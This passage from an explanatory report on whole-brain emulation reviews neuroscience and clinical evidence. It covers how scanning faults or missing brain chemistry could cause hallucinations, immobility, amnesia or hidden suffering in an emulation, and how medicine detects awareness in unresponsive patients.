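The conditioning experiments suggest that people hallucinate because they rely too much on their expectations. Two newer studies support this explanation. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) reports that people prone to hallucinations depend more on expectation when speech is hard to hear. In *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* (2026), more than 800 adolescents and young adults looked at degraded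 images and listened to degraded sounds. Those who reported more faces and speech tended to have more psychotic symptoms and were more likely to be at high risk of psychosis. The researchers think overly strong expectations best explain this result, but they could not rule out other explanations.

Other findings suggest the opposite, that expectations in schizophrenia are too weak. Most people who look into a hollow mask see an ordinary face, because they expect faces to bulge outwards. People with schizophrenia are less easily fooled, at least during some phases of the illness. In the fishing task, patients gave less weight than healthy people to the baskets, which supplied the prior.

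Weak predictions could also make a person's own inner speech seem to come from someone else. When people speak, even silently, the brain predicts the result and dampens its response to it, much as the motor system predicts how a movement will feel. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (2020) finds some support for this explanation in studies of speech, but the results are inconsistent. The evidence from eye movements and from tasks that involve pressing with a set force is somewhat better.

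A common reply is that both sides are right about different levels of the brain. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (2026) outlines how weak expectations in sensory areas could let stray signals seem important, with the brain compensating by relying more on its general beliefs. In *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis*, Sterzer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also consider whether psychosis involves strong priors, weak priors or both. Adams and colleagues suggested that weak expectations are the lasting condition and that acute psychosis may begin when the brain overcorrects.

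A brain could plausibly have strong priors at one level and weak priors at another, since it has many expectations and they need not all be wrong in the same direction. But a theory that allows both can explain almost any result after the fact. To be testable, it has to predict in advance which level will be abnormal in which task.

Buck and colleagues' simulations also show that "strong prior" is too vague a description. The researchers first modelled it as slow learning, which makes a listener keep old expectations for longer. Slow learning produced the hallucination-like pattern only when the listener also started with a bias towards hearing signals, which a listener who learned at a normal rate would soon correct. An emulation running with learning switched off could not correct the bias at all, so the bias might be the only error needed to produce the pattern.

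The team also found that standard listening tasks can't reliably distinguish between the models that passed. They propose a task that independently varies the chance of a signal and the reward for reporting one. Until researchers run such experiments on patients, an emulation's engineers would not know which parameter to suspect. Weakening every expectation could make the problem worse if the faulty ones were already too weak.

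### Hallucinations from missing input

People can also hallucinate when the brain is largely healthy. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see things that aren't there, often in vivid detail. Some see figures in elaborate costumes. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) reports that about 15 percent of visually impaired patients have such complex hallucinations, and about half see simpler things such as flashes and dots. People with the syndrome generally know that what they see is unreal, unlike patients with Anton syndrome.

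Reichert and colleagues think the cause could be homeostatic compensation, the slow self-regulation of neurons described earlier. They trained a network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in such a way that it could generate digits as well as recognise them. Each unit then adjusted its own excitability:

$$\text{change in excitability} = \eta\,(\text{normal activity} - \text{current activity}),$$

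where $\eta$ sets the speed of the adjustment.

When the team blacked out 65 percent of the pixels in each image, the units became less active and the network misread many of the digits. As the units grew more excitable, the network initially recovered most of its accuracy.

The team then gave the network nothing but blank images. Its activity fell, and for a while its internal state matched the blank input. As the units kept adjusting, digits suddenly appeared in its activity, and the network switched between different ones. Some patients who lose their sight abruptly also don't hallucinate until hours or days later. When the team added random specks to the blank images, the digits appeared after less adjustment.

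The network is far simpler than a visual cortex, and its "hallucinations" are images the researchers decoded from its activity. Still, it shows that a healthy self-regulating process can produce organised false images without any error in the learned connections. *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* (2026) extends the idea to visual hallucinations in psychosis and in dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease in which they are common. It argues that in all three conditions, disrupted signals from the eyes or early visual areas lead the brain to rely more on its expectations.

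Poor visual input may be the most direct route to hallucinations in an emulation. Its eyes would be simulated or replaced by a camera, and early versions of these might be poor. If its neurons regulated themselves as real ones do, it could begin to see things after hours or days of brain time even if the brain was copied accurately, and the remedy would be to improve the visual input.

Leaving out self-regulation would not necessarily prevent the problem, because the builders might make the same adjustment by hand. If the visual cortex fires too little because it receives little input, they might make its neurons more excitable until they fire as often as a sighted person's. This is the adjustment that produced false digits in the network. Replacing the missing input with random noise, as the Blue Brain team did for its patch of rat cortex, could have a similar effect.

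### From these models to an emulation

None of these models was built from a brain scan, and none of the researchers simulated scanning errors. They chose each parameter because they already suspected it was involved in psychosis. The models show that certain changes can cause psychosis-like behaviour, but not how often errors in an emulation would produce those changes.

Precision in an emulation would also depend on the combined effect of many synapses and ion channels, rather than on a single number that a builder enters. To make sensory precision 16 times too low, errors across a large population of cells would have to push in the same direction. Random tracing errors are unlikely to do this and would mostly add noise. When Buck and colleagues added noise to their simulated listener's senses, the listener became more confident in its false reports but not more inclined to report signals.

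Systematic errors are more worrying. Builders could misjudge one type of receptor throughout the brain, or set dopamine levels too high. Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis is good evidence that changing one type of receptor can make a healthy adult psychotic. But the disease usually also causes seizures, memory loss, strange movements or reduced consciousness, because the same receptors serve different functions in different circuits.

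An emulation with a widespread error of this kind might therefore resemble a patient with delirium, the state of confusion that often accompanies a serious infection or drug poisoning. People with delirium can't keep their attention on anything for long, and they may see things that aren't there and be lucid an hour later. The emulation would probably not resemble a typical patient with schizophrenia, who may be fully alert and hold a detailed delusion for years.

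## What would happen if brain chemistry and learning were left out?

People with too little dopamine in their brains can sit motionless for years, although their muscles and the nerves that control them still work. An emulation without working brain chemistry might be just as still. It might also be unable to form new memories if its synapses never change, as in most brain models so far.

### What a wiring map leaves out

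Electron microscope images miss these parts of a brain, or show them only in part:

| Missing part | What it does | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators | Change how whole populations of neurons respond, for seconds to hours | Some of the cells that release them, but not how far they spread |
| Neuropeptides | Carry slower signals, often to cells with no synapse nearby | The packets that store them, but not which peptide is inside |
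| Receptors | Determine whether a chemical excites a cell, inhibits it or does nothing | Almost nothing |
| Hormones | Carry signals through the blood | Almost nothing |
| Glia | Clear away used transmitter and regulate the fluid around neurons | Their shapes, but not their activity |
| Learning rules | Determine when a synapse grows stronger or weaker | The synapse's size at death, but not the rule |

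The same wiring can produce different behaviour depending on these missing parts. The crab's stomach circuit has about 27 neurons and generates two rhythms, the fast pyloric rhythm described earlier and a slower one for chewing. Many of the neurons can join either rhythm. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the circuit. They can make a steadily firing cell fire in bursts, or silence a synapse that is visible under a microscope. When experimenters isolate the circuit, the pyloric rhythm stops because the circuit loses its supply of neuromodulators.

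In the worm *C. elegans*, a single sensory neuron can make the animal either avoid a pheromone or gather with other worms. Its chemical synapses drive avoidance and its electrical junctions promote gathering, but a neuropeptide receptor on another cell can suppress the gathering. The wiring map alone isn't enough to predict which the worm will do. *Beyond the connectome* argues more generally that each wiring map contains several circuits, only some of which are active at any moment.

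The worm also shows how much signalling happens outside synapses. *Neuropeptidergic Connectome Integration* (2026), a plan from the worm simulation project OpenWorm, counts 31,479 interactions between neuropeptides and receptors, only about 5 percent of which overlap with the synaptic map. The project plans to add these interactions to its simulation as a slow layer that governs states such as arousal and stress. If human brains are similar, an emulation with perfect wiring could still lack many of the signals that make a person alert, hungry or afraid.

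### What the fly models include

Huang and colleagues left out the output synapses of 2,770 neurons, 14 percent of their model, because these cells probably release neuromodulators. They argued that the omission was safe because neuromodulators act slowly and matter little over milliseconds to seconds. That argument is reasonable for their ten-second runs, but not for an emulation that has to hold a conversation. They planned to add these synapses before simulating behaviour over minutes and hours.

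Recent models go only a little further. Minnick and colleagues kept the cells that release dopamine and serotonin but treated both chemicals as ordinary fast excitation. Asis let dopamine weaken the synapses through which a fly learns about smells, but kept all other synapses fixed. No existing model has everything Schons thinks an emulation needs at a minimum: wiring, some non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and synapses that change with activity.

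Thirst is a simple example of what would be lost. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis when it tastes water. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, water activates the feeding motor neuron MN9, while in the model of Minnick and colleagues, water alone never does. Neither model simulates thirst, so each produces the same response to water whether or not the fly it represents is thirsty.

### Too little dopamine

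The striatum, a region deep in the brain, helps to select actions. Dopamine excites one set of striatal cells that promotes movement and inhibits another that suppresses it. Suppose both sets fire at 50 units without dopamine and cancel out. Dopamine might raise the promoting cells to 60 and lower the suppressing cells to 40, for a net push of 20 towards moving. If a modeller treats dopamine as plain excitation, as the fly model does, both sets rise to 60 and the net push is still zero. Adding dopamine with the wrong rule would then be no better than leaving it out. The real striatum is more complicated, since both sets of cells are active when a person moves, but dopamine's effect still depends on receptors that the images barely show.

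In Parkinson's disease, the cells that supply the striatum with dopamine gradually die. Movements become slow and small, muscles stiffen, and many patients have a tremor. Other diseases and drugs can cause the same symptoms, which doctors call parkinsonism. In Parkinson's disease, they usually appear only after the striatum has lost more than half its dopamine, partly because the remaining cells compensate. An emulation would have had no time to compensate, so a smaller shortage might cause symptoms.

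The closest human parallel to an emulation starting up without dopamine is the case of four people in California who, in 1982, injected a home-made opioid contaminated with MPTP, a chemical that kills dopamine-producing cells (Langston, Ballard and colleagues, 1983). They quickly developed severe parkinsonism and could hardly move or speak. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, helped them considerably. These cases are strong evidence that losing mainly one small group of cells can immobilise an adult whose brain is otherwise largely healthy.

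Many survivors of encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic brain disease of the 1910s and 1920s, developed parkinsonism, sometimes years after the infection. In *Awakenings* (1973), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes patients in a New York hospital who had barely moved or spoken for decades. When Sacks gave them levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, in 1969, some began to walk and talk within days or weeks. Many then developed tics, agitation or hallucinations, or swung between frantic activity and immobility. These are case histories rather than a controlled trial, and the disease had damaged more than the cells that make dopamine. Still, they suggest that restoring one missing chemical in an emulation might not produce a stable recovery.

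### When nothing seems worth doing

People with akinetic mutism are awake, and their eyes may follow a visitor across the room, but they hardly ever speak or move, though they are not paralysed. The usual cause is damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, or to the pathways that connect them with the striatum and other deep structures. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a woman who recovered after a stroke in this area. She said her mind had been empty and nothing had mattered, and she did not remember being frightened by her silence.

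Drugs that imitate dopamine have helped some patients with akinetic mutism, but the evidence comes mostly from single cases. Such drugs would probably do little if the pathways were missing. An emulation could have akinetic mutism either because it left out the effects of dopamine or because of tracing errors, which tend to break long pathways.

Apathy is a milder loss of drive. As a rough model, suppose a person starts an action when

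$$mV > C,$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, $C$ is the effort, and $m$ is how strongly reward motivates them. If $m$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the reward has to be worth more than twice the effort. The person still eats a meal that someone puts in front of them but no longer cooks one. Chong and colleagues (2015) found that people with Parkinson's disease were more willing to squeeze a handgrip hard for a reward when they were taking their dopamine medication than when they were not.

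An apathetic emulation might answer every question correctly but never start a conversation. Testers who asked all the questions would probably miss the problem.

### Catatonia

People with catatonia may be mute and motionless, hold an odd posture for hours, or resist being moved. Catatonia can accompany severe mood disorders, schizophrenia and anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis. Lorazepam, a sedative that strengthens inhibition through GABA receptors, relieves most cases, sometimes within minutes. Drugs that block dopamine can make catatonia worse. Researchers don't fully understand the mechanism, but the response to lorazepam shows that stillness doesn't always mean a brain has too much inhibition. Weakening inhibition could therefore be the wrong way to wake a motionless emulation.

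Some people with catatonia suffer intensely. Northoff, Krill and colleagues (1998) asked patients with catatonia and patients with Parkinson's disease what being immobile was like. The Parkinson's patients were mostly troubled by their difficulty in moving, while the catatonia patients said less about movement and more about overwhelming emotions, especially fear. The catatonia patients gave these accounts after recovering, so their memories may be incomplete. Not everyone with catatonia reports distress.

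### Would an emulation without serotonin be depressed?

There is little evidence that low serotonin causes depression in people, so an emulation with too little serotonin might not be depressed. Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) reviewed several lines of research and found no consistent sign that depressed people have lower serotonin levels or activity. Diets that reduce the brain's production of serotonin do not make most healthy volunteers depressed, although they can bring symptoms back in some people who have recovered on antidepressants.

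Antidepressants that act on serotonin work somewhat better than placebos on average, but this doesn't show that a lack of serotonin caused the illness. A steroid cream can soothe a rash that wasn't caused by a lack of steroids. The drugs also change serotonin levels within hours, while mood usually takes weeks to improve.

Critics of the review argued that it relied on crude, indirect measures and dismissed some positive findings. Erritzoe and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to estimate how much serotonin people released after taking amphetamine, and found a smaller release in 17 depressed patients than in 20 healthy people. The study was too small to settle the question and can't show whether the reduced release or the depression came first. Serotonin may well contribute to some depression, but the simple deficiency theory has weak support.

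The effects of leaving out serotonin are unclear as well. People have at least 14 types of serotonin receptor, some of which excite cells while others inhibit them, and serotonin also affects sleep, appetite and nausea. If the builders instead fixed every neuromodulator at a typical level, the emulation might be stuck in one mood. For example, it might understand that a friend had died but feel no different.

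There is better evidence that abnormal activity in a particular part of the brain can cause misery. Bejjani, Damier and colleagues (1999) described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Her doctors were testing electrodes implanted in her brain to treat her movement symptoms. When they switched on one contact, she began to cry and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling disappeared within about 90 seconds after they switched the contact off. This is a single case, but it suggests that an emulation with normal serotonin could be in despair because one small circuit was overactive or underactive.

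### Synapses that never change

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy who became known in research as H.M. The operation reduced his seizures but left him almost unable to form new memories of facts or events. Scoville and Milner reported in 1957 that when a psychologist tested him in 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27.

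H.M. kept his above-average intelligence, his language and most of his older memories, though he lost some from the years before the operation. He could hold a number in mind while he repeated it to himself, but forgot it when something distracted him. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before.

An emulation with fixed synapses would resemble H.M. in conversation. Patterns of firing might hold a sentence in mind for several seconds, so it could answer sensibly and then ask the same question again five minutes later. In other ways its amnesia would be worse. H.M.'s remaining synapses could still change, which is how he learned mirror drawing. The emulation could not learn any new skills, and it would never get used to a virtual body that felt slightly different from the original one. But a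 good scan would preserve the hippocampus and its existing connections, so the emulation need not lose earlier memories as H.M. did.

Adding plasticity with the wrong learning rule would cause a different problem. Asis's model has no pain sensors, so Asis punished a virtual fly by activating 12 dopamine neurons each time it reached an odour. The fly slowed from 2.14 to about 0.2 millimetres per second. Asis then reversed the order, delivering dopamine before the odour. With a rule that could both weaken and strengthen synapses, the fly returned to about 97 percent of its original speed, and it relearned and unlearned the punishment in all four cycles. With a rule that could only weaken synapses, it recovered to 0.95 millimetres per second after the first cycle and never exceeded 0.32 after that.

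A human emulation with a similar fault might acquire fears easily but be unable to lose them. The comparison is loose because Asis wrote both rules by hand, and because people overcome fears partly by learning something new rather than by erasing the old memory.

### Which faults would hurt?

A fault that causes severe disability may cause no distress. Someone with akinetic mutism may not mind being unable to act, while someone with catatonia may be terrified. Among people with amnesia, H.M. was usually calm, but the British musician Clive Wearing, who lost the ability to form new memories after a brain infection, was often distressed and wrote repeatedly in his diary that he had just woken up for the first time. An emulation with fixed synapses could still feel pain, but it would not remember the pain afterwards.

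The intensity of pain (how strong it feels) can change separately from its unpleasantness (how much it bothers the person). Rainville, Duncan and colleagues (1997) asked hypnotised volunteers to put a hand in painfully hot water and used suggestion to change how unpleasant it was without changing how intense it felt. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, changed with the unpleasantness, while activity in the main area for bodily sensation did not.

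In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, people recognise pain but don't seem to mind it. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) studied six such patients. They could tell painful stimuli from harmless ones and had normal pain thresholds, but they didn't pull away, and some smiled. All six had damage that included the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain. An emulation with a similar fault could truthfully report severe pain without suffering. By contrast, the woman with the electrodes suffered intensely without a painful stimulus.

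A team could not rule out suffering just because these areas were faulty. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2016) described a man with extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides who still found pain unpleasant. Conversely, Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985) found that H.M. never described heat as painful, however intense it was, even though the damage to his brain was mostly in areas better known for memory and emotion.

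The most worrying faults are probably those that leave emotion working but block action. When Minnick and colleagues activated cells in their model that detect an approaching object, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump fired about 45 times a second, but the motor neuron for the jump did not respond. In a real fly, electrical junctions carry much of the signal between these two neurons. The map showed only 13 chemical synapses between them, 0.5 percent of the motor neuron's input. The motor neuron responded when the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side. Nobody knows whether a fly feels fear, but a human emulation with the same kind of fault might recognise a threat and be frightened but be unable to move.

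A silent, still emulation could therefore be indifferent, be trapped and afraid, or have no experience at all. An emulation with fixed synapses would not remember the silence, so engineers who later got it talking could not find out by asking. They would need some way to detect awareness during the silence, as doctors do with unresponsive patients.

### Must the scan include molecules?

Some researchers think modellers can infer most of the missing chemistry. Neurons of the same type tend to make similar receptors and transmitters, so once a scan has identified each cell's type, measurements from other brains could fill in the details. Researchers built the worm's neuropeptide map in roughly this way, from data on which cells make each peptide and receptor. *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain* takes a similar approach to the fly's hormone-releasing cells.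 These cells have very few ordinary output synapses, so the paper uses gene activity data to infer which cells their signals might reach.

Memory may need even less molecular detail. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies or brains for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. The respondents have an interest in that being true, since current methods preserve connections best. The question also covered only memory, not mood or drive.

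The case for scanning molecules is that people differ and that inferences about important cells can be wrong. As described earlier, even crab neurons of the same type vary widely, and averaging them can produce a cell unlike any real one. In the data used by Minnick and colleagues, the software that identifies transmitters gave the wrong sign (excitatory or inhibitory) to 2,732 of the 60,448 neurons with a single verified transmitter, or 4.5 percent. Because of one such error, two large cells that normally inhibit the fly's odour-coding neurons excited them in the model. Correcting these two cells reduced the share of odour-coding neurons that responded to a smell from 68 to 42 percent, still far above the normal range.

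Expansion microscopy swells preserved tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve finer detail, and it can both trace cells and label chosen proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest measuring structure, molecules and activity together in small animals, learning how the three relate, and using the results to infer what can't be measured in larger brains. Nobody has yet shown that such inferences would work for a human brain.

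The amount of molecular detail needed also depends on the goal. Typical molecular values from healthy people might be enough to produce an emulation that can move, learn and feel well, if the values work together. Reproducing one person's temperament could require measurements from their own brain. If that person had been depressed, typical values might make the copy happier but less accurate.

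## What has medicine learned about awareness in people who cannot communicate?

Doctors regularly have to judge whether a silent, motionless patient is aware of anything. Until about twenty years ago, they relied almost entirely on behaviour. Brain recordings have since revealed signs of awareness in many patients who seemed to have none, but the same tests miss many people who are certainly conscious.

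After a severe brain injury, a person may fall into a coma, in which their eyes stay closed and they can't be woken. Some patients then enter a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show small or inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. These signs are easy to overlook. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, cite a misdiagnosis rate of nearly 40 percent when doctors don't use a sensitive scale.

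Covert awareness is awareness in a person whose behaviour shows no sign of it. Researchers had used 25 labels for it and related conditions before Schnakers and colleagues asked 96 experts to agree on one. The experts approved a definition that covers patients who may be able to follow commands or communicate by changing their brain activity. It excludes aware patients who can't do this, perhaps because they no longer understand speech, and most tests for covert awareness would miss them too.

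### Imagining tennis

In 2005, a 23-year-old woman suffered a severe brain injury in a road accident. Five months later, she met the criteria for a vegetative state. Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006) put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of neural activity. They sometimes asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, and sometimes to imagine walking through her house. Imagining tennis activated her supplementary motor area, while imagining the house activated areas involved in navigation. The team could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

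The Psychologist reported that the neurologist Lionel Naccache urged caution, asking why the woman made no deliberate movements if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged. In a later scan of a covertly aware patient, Fernández-Espejo, Rossit and Owen (2015) found damage to the fibres connecting the thalamus to the motor cortex. Such damage is one possible answer, because it could block movements the patient intends.

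Other critics suggested that the word "tennis" might activate motor areas automatically. Owen's team replied persuasively that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds, until they told the woman to rest, and that healthy people who merely heard the same words did not respond this way. It is also safer to infer awareness in a patient like her than in an emulation, because she had certainly been conscious before the accident.

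Monti and colleagues (2010) gave the same tasks to 54 patients, 23 of them vegetative and 31 minimally conscious. Five could change their brain activity on request. Further bedside tests found some sign of awareness in three of the five, but none in the other two. One man then used the method to answer questions such as whether his father's name was Alexander, although nobody could communicate with him at the bedside. He imagined tennis for one answer and his house for the other. He got five out of six questions right, and the sixth produced almost no activity.

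Doctors can also use the method to ask patients whether they are suffering. Scott Routley, a Canadian, had been considered vegetative by his doctors for 12 years when the BBC filmed Owen asking him in 2012 whether he was in pain. Routley's brain activity indicated that he was not.

### About one in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six specialist centres tested 353 adults with functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who did not obey commands at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) responded to commands with their brain activity. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients whose behaviour suggested a coma or vegetative state.

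The other 112 patients could obey commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, so they were certainly conscious to some degree. Only 43 of them, or 38 percent, passed a brain test. The results depended heavily on which tests a patient took:

| Tests taken | Passed, among patients who did not obey at the bedside | Passed, among patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
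| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |

Patients probably fail partly because the tests are hard. A patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the mental effort for minutes, whereas squeezing a hand takes only a moment. The centres' methods detected awareness in only 70 to 100 percent of even healthy volunteers. Some patients also drift in and out of awareness, which may be why functional MRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

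The 25 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general. The share ranged from 2 to 45 percent across centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently. Many of the patients had survived for months and had access to a research hospital. The cause of injury also seems to matter. Among unresponsive patients, 36 percent of those with traumatic injuries passed the test, compared with 9 percent of those whose brains had been starved of oxygen, usually after a cardiac arrest.

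A patient who shows no response to commands in a scanner may still be aware. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes a woman who showed no such response but later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

Aphasia can make tests miss awareness more systematically. Someone with severe Wernicke's aphasia might be fully awake and frightened but fail both the bedside examination and the scan because they cannot understand instructions such as "imagine playing tennis". *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication* (2025) lists some alternatives. Passive tests record the brain's response to speech or the patient's own name without requiring the patient to do anything, and resting tests measure metabolism or the connections between brain areas. Only the resting tests avoid language, but they are less direct measures of awareness, because normal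 sugar consumption in a brain area does not show that the patient is experiencing anything.

### Passing a test that never took place

Some positive results may be false. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods for finding responses to commands in EEG recordings. They ran these methods on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false.

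Seven of the methods classified between 0 and 7 percent of 974 patients as responding. The other three classified 14, 22 and 23 percent as responding, and did about as badly on 730 new patients. They also detected responses in 12 to 27 percent of people who were in a coma a day after a cardiac arrest. Repeating the test with one of these three methods made the results worse, raising the share of patients with at least one positive result from 14 percent after one run to 63 percent after seven.

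One method wrongly treated overlapping measurements from a single command as independent evidence, which made chance differences look significant. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, false positives fell from 23 percent to under 1 percent in new patients. The corrected method still distinguished imagined movement from rest in 93 percent of sessions with stroke patients. The rebuilt methods may not match the originals. A second attempt to rebuild two of them from the same publications gave quite different results, which means the publications don't describe the methods fully enough for others to check them.

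Some of the 60 patients Bodien and colleagues identified may be false positives, because they cite the method with the overlapping measurements among those their centres had tried on healthy people. But the evidence for covert awareness doesn't depend on that method. Claassen and colleagues (2019) used one of the more reliable methods on 104 recently injured patients and found responses in 15 percent. These responses were probably not just noise, because they predicted recovery. A year later, 44 percent of the patients who had responded could manage alone for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14 percent of the others.

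The two kinds of error affect different conclusions. Suppose half of a group of unresponsive patients are aware, and a test detects 38 percent of the aware patients but also mistakenly passes 5 percent of the unaware ones. A patient who passes has an 88 percent chance of being aware, but one who fails still has a 39 percent chance. If the test mistakenly passes 23 percent of unaware patients, the chance after a pass drops to 62 percent.

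The American Academy of Neurology's *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018), which the academy reaffirmed in July 2024, allow such tests when bedside results remain ambiguous. European guidance from 2020 suggests considering them as part of a wider assessment. Both recommendations are weak, although Hawkins writes that many professional societies now recommend routine testing. In practice, few hospitals can provide it. In *Disorders of consciousness diagnosis, interventions, and prognostication for the intensivist*, Bodien, Busl and colleagues (2026) report that a panel of 18 intensive care experts reviewed the newer scans, EEG methods and blood tests and found that their use in ordinary care was still limited.

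A cheaper approach, which needs no scanner, is to examine behaviour more closely. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements* (2025) describes software that checks for facial movements after a command that are too small for an examiner to notice. The patient must still understand the command and move.

### Measuring the brain's echo

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior*. It measures how complex the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse is, and doesn't require the patient to understand language or make an effort. The idea is that the parts of a conscious brain influence one another but do different things, so a disturbance in one place should cause a widespread and varied response.

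The measurement has four steps:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire.
2. EEG electrodes record the response for about 300 milliseconds.
3. Software estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals and makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 where the activity is significantly different from the activity before the pulse, and a 0 everywhere else.
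4. A compression algorithm measures how much of the table is repetition.

The algorithm, called Lempel-Ziv, reads the digits in order and cuts them into pieces, starting a new piece whenever the current one stops being a copy of something earlier. These three strings are equally long:

| Digits | Pieces | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0, then the rest | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, then the rest | 3 |
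| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 |

If a table of $L$ digits gives $c$ pieces, the index is

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}.$$

Here $H$ is 1 when half the digits are ones, and approaches 0 when nearly all the digits are the same. Dividing by $H$ keeps the score from simply reflecting how much of the brain responded. For a large table, a response with no pattern would score about 1.

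In deep sleep, the response to the pulse usually stays close to the coil or spreads as one uniform wave. Either pattern compresses well, so the score is low. Casali and colleagues found scores of 0.19 to 0.31 in patients who appeared to be unconscious, 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious patients, and 0.51 to 0.62 in two patients who were paralysed but fully aware.

To set a threshold, researchers needed people who could say whether they had been conscious. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) reports measurements from 150 people, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate. Some recordings came from people who were awake, dreaming, or unresponsive on ketamine but later described vivid dreams. Others came from people who said, after deep sleep or anaesthesia, that they had experienced nothing.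 A cutoff of 0.31 on the index separated the two sets of recordings perfectly. Among patients who could not report their experience, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients and 9 of 43 vegetative patients scored above the cutoff.

*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports that an independent team got similar results with 24 patients. Of 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above the cutoff, as did 4 of 11 vegetative patients. These four may have been covertly aware, or their brains may have been capable of consciousness without being conscious at the time. No independent test can determine which. Because the study included only 12 minimally conscious patients, the true share that the index can detect could be anywhere from about 62 to nearly 100 percent.

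A low score therefore doesn't prove that someone is unconscious. In these two studies, at least three patients who showed signs of awareness scored at or below the cutoff. The coil reaches only the outer parts of the brain, and a pulse to damaged tissue may produce almost no response even if other areas work. So researchers stimulate several places and use the highest score.

To set the cutoff, researchers classified a recording as unconscious if the person remembered no experience. If some of these people had simple experiences and forgot them, the cutoff is too high and the index will miss such experiences. *Covert Consciousness*, by members of an international coma research campaign, discusses the general problem that nobody can check such a test against the experiences of people who never report any. The cutoff also comes from recordings of human brains made through the skull, so it would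 have no established meaning for an emulation.

The index is hard to use outside research hospitals because it requires at least 60 electrodes and heavy computation. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) describes a faster version that needs fewer electrodes and detected 91.9 percent of minimally conscious patients, slightly fewer than the original.

### Answering under anaesthesia

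Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant along with the anaesthetic, so they cannot move even if they are awake. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff on one arm before giving the relaxant, so that the drug doesn't reach the hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

Sanders and colleagues (2017) asked 260 anaesthetised patients to squeeze a hand just after a doctor had put a breathing tube down their throat. Twelve (4.6 percent) did, and five of the twelve squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. In a later study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, 11 percent responded (Lennertz and colleagues, 2023). In pooled results from older studies, about a third of patients responded, partly because some of the anaesthetics were lighter than usual.

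When researchers interview people after surgery, only one or two in a thousand recall being awake during it, whereas 46 in a thousand responded in the 2017 study. Most episodes evidently leave no memory that the patient can report. As with seizures, a lack of memory is weak evidence that the patient felt nothing at the time.

Patients who respond to a request may not be fully conscious, however. The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit points out that patients hardly ever move the free hand unless someone speaks to them, which is strange for a person who has woken up during surgery. Pandit suggests that many are in an intermediate state, able to respond but detached from what is happening. That may be true of most responders, but it is less plausible for those who reported pain.

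Anaesthesia also shows that a test of awareness can fail in the people who need it most. Many hospitals monitor patients with the bispectral index, which converts EEG signals into a score from 0 to 100. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60. Schuller and colleagues (2015) gave muscle relaxants, but no anaesthetic, to ten awake volunteers. Their scores fell as low as 44, although they remained conscious. The score apparently depends partly on electrical signals from the forehead muscles, which are normally active in awake people but were silenced by the paralysis.

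### Locked in

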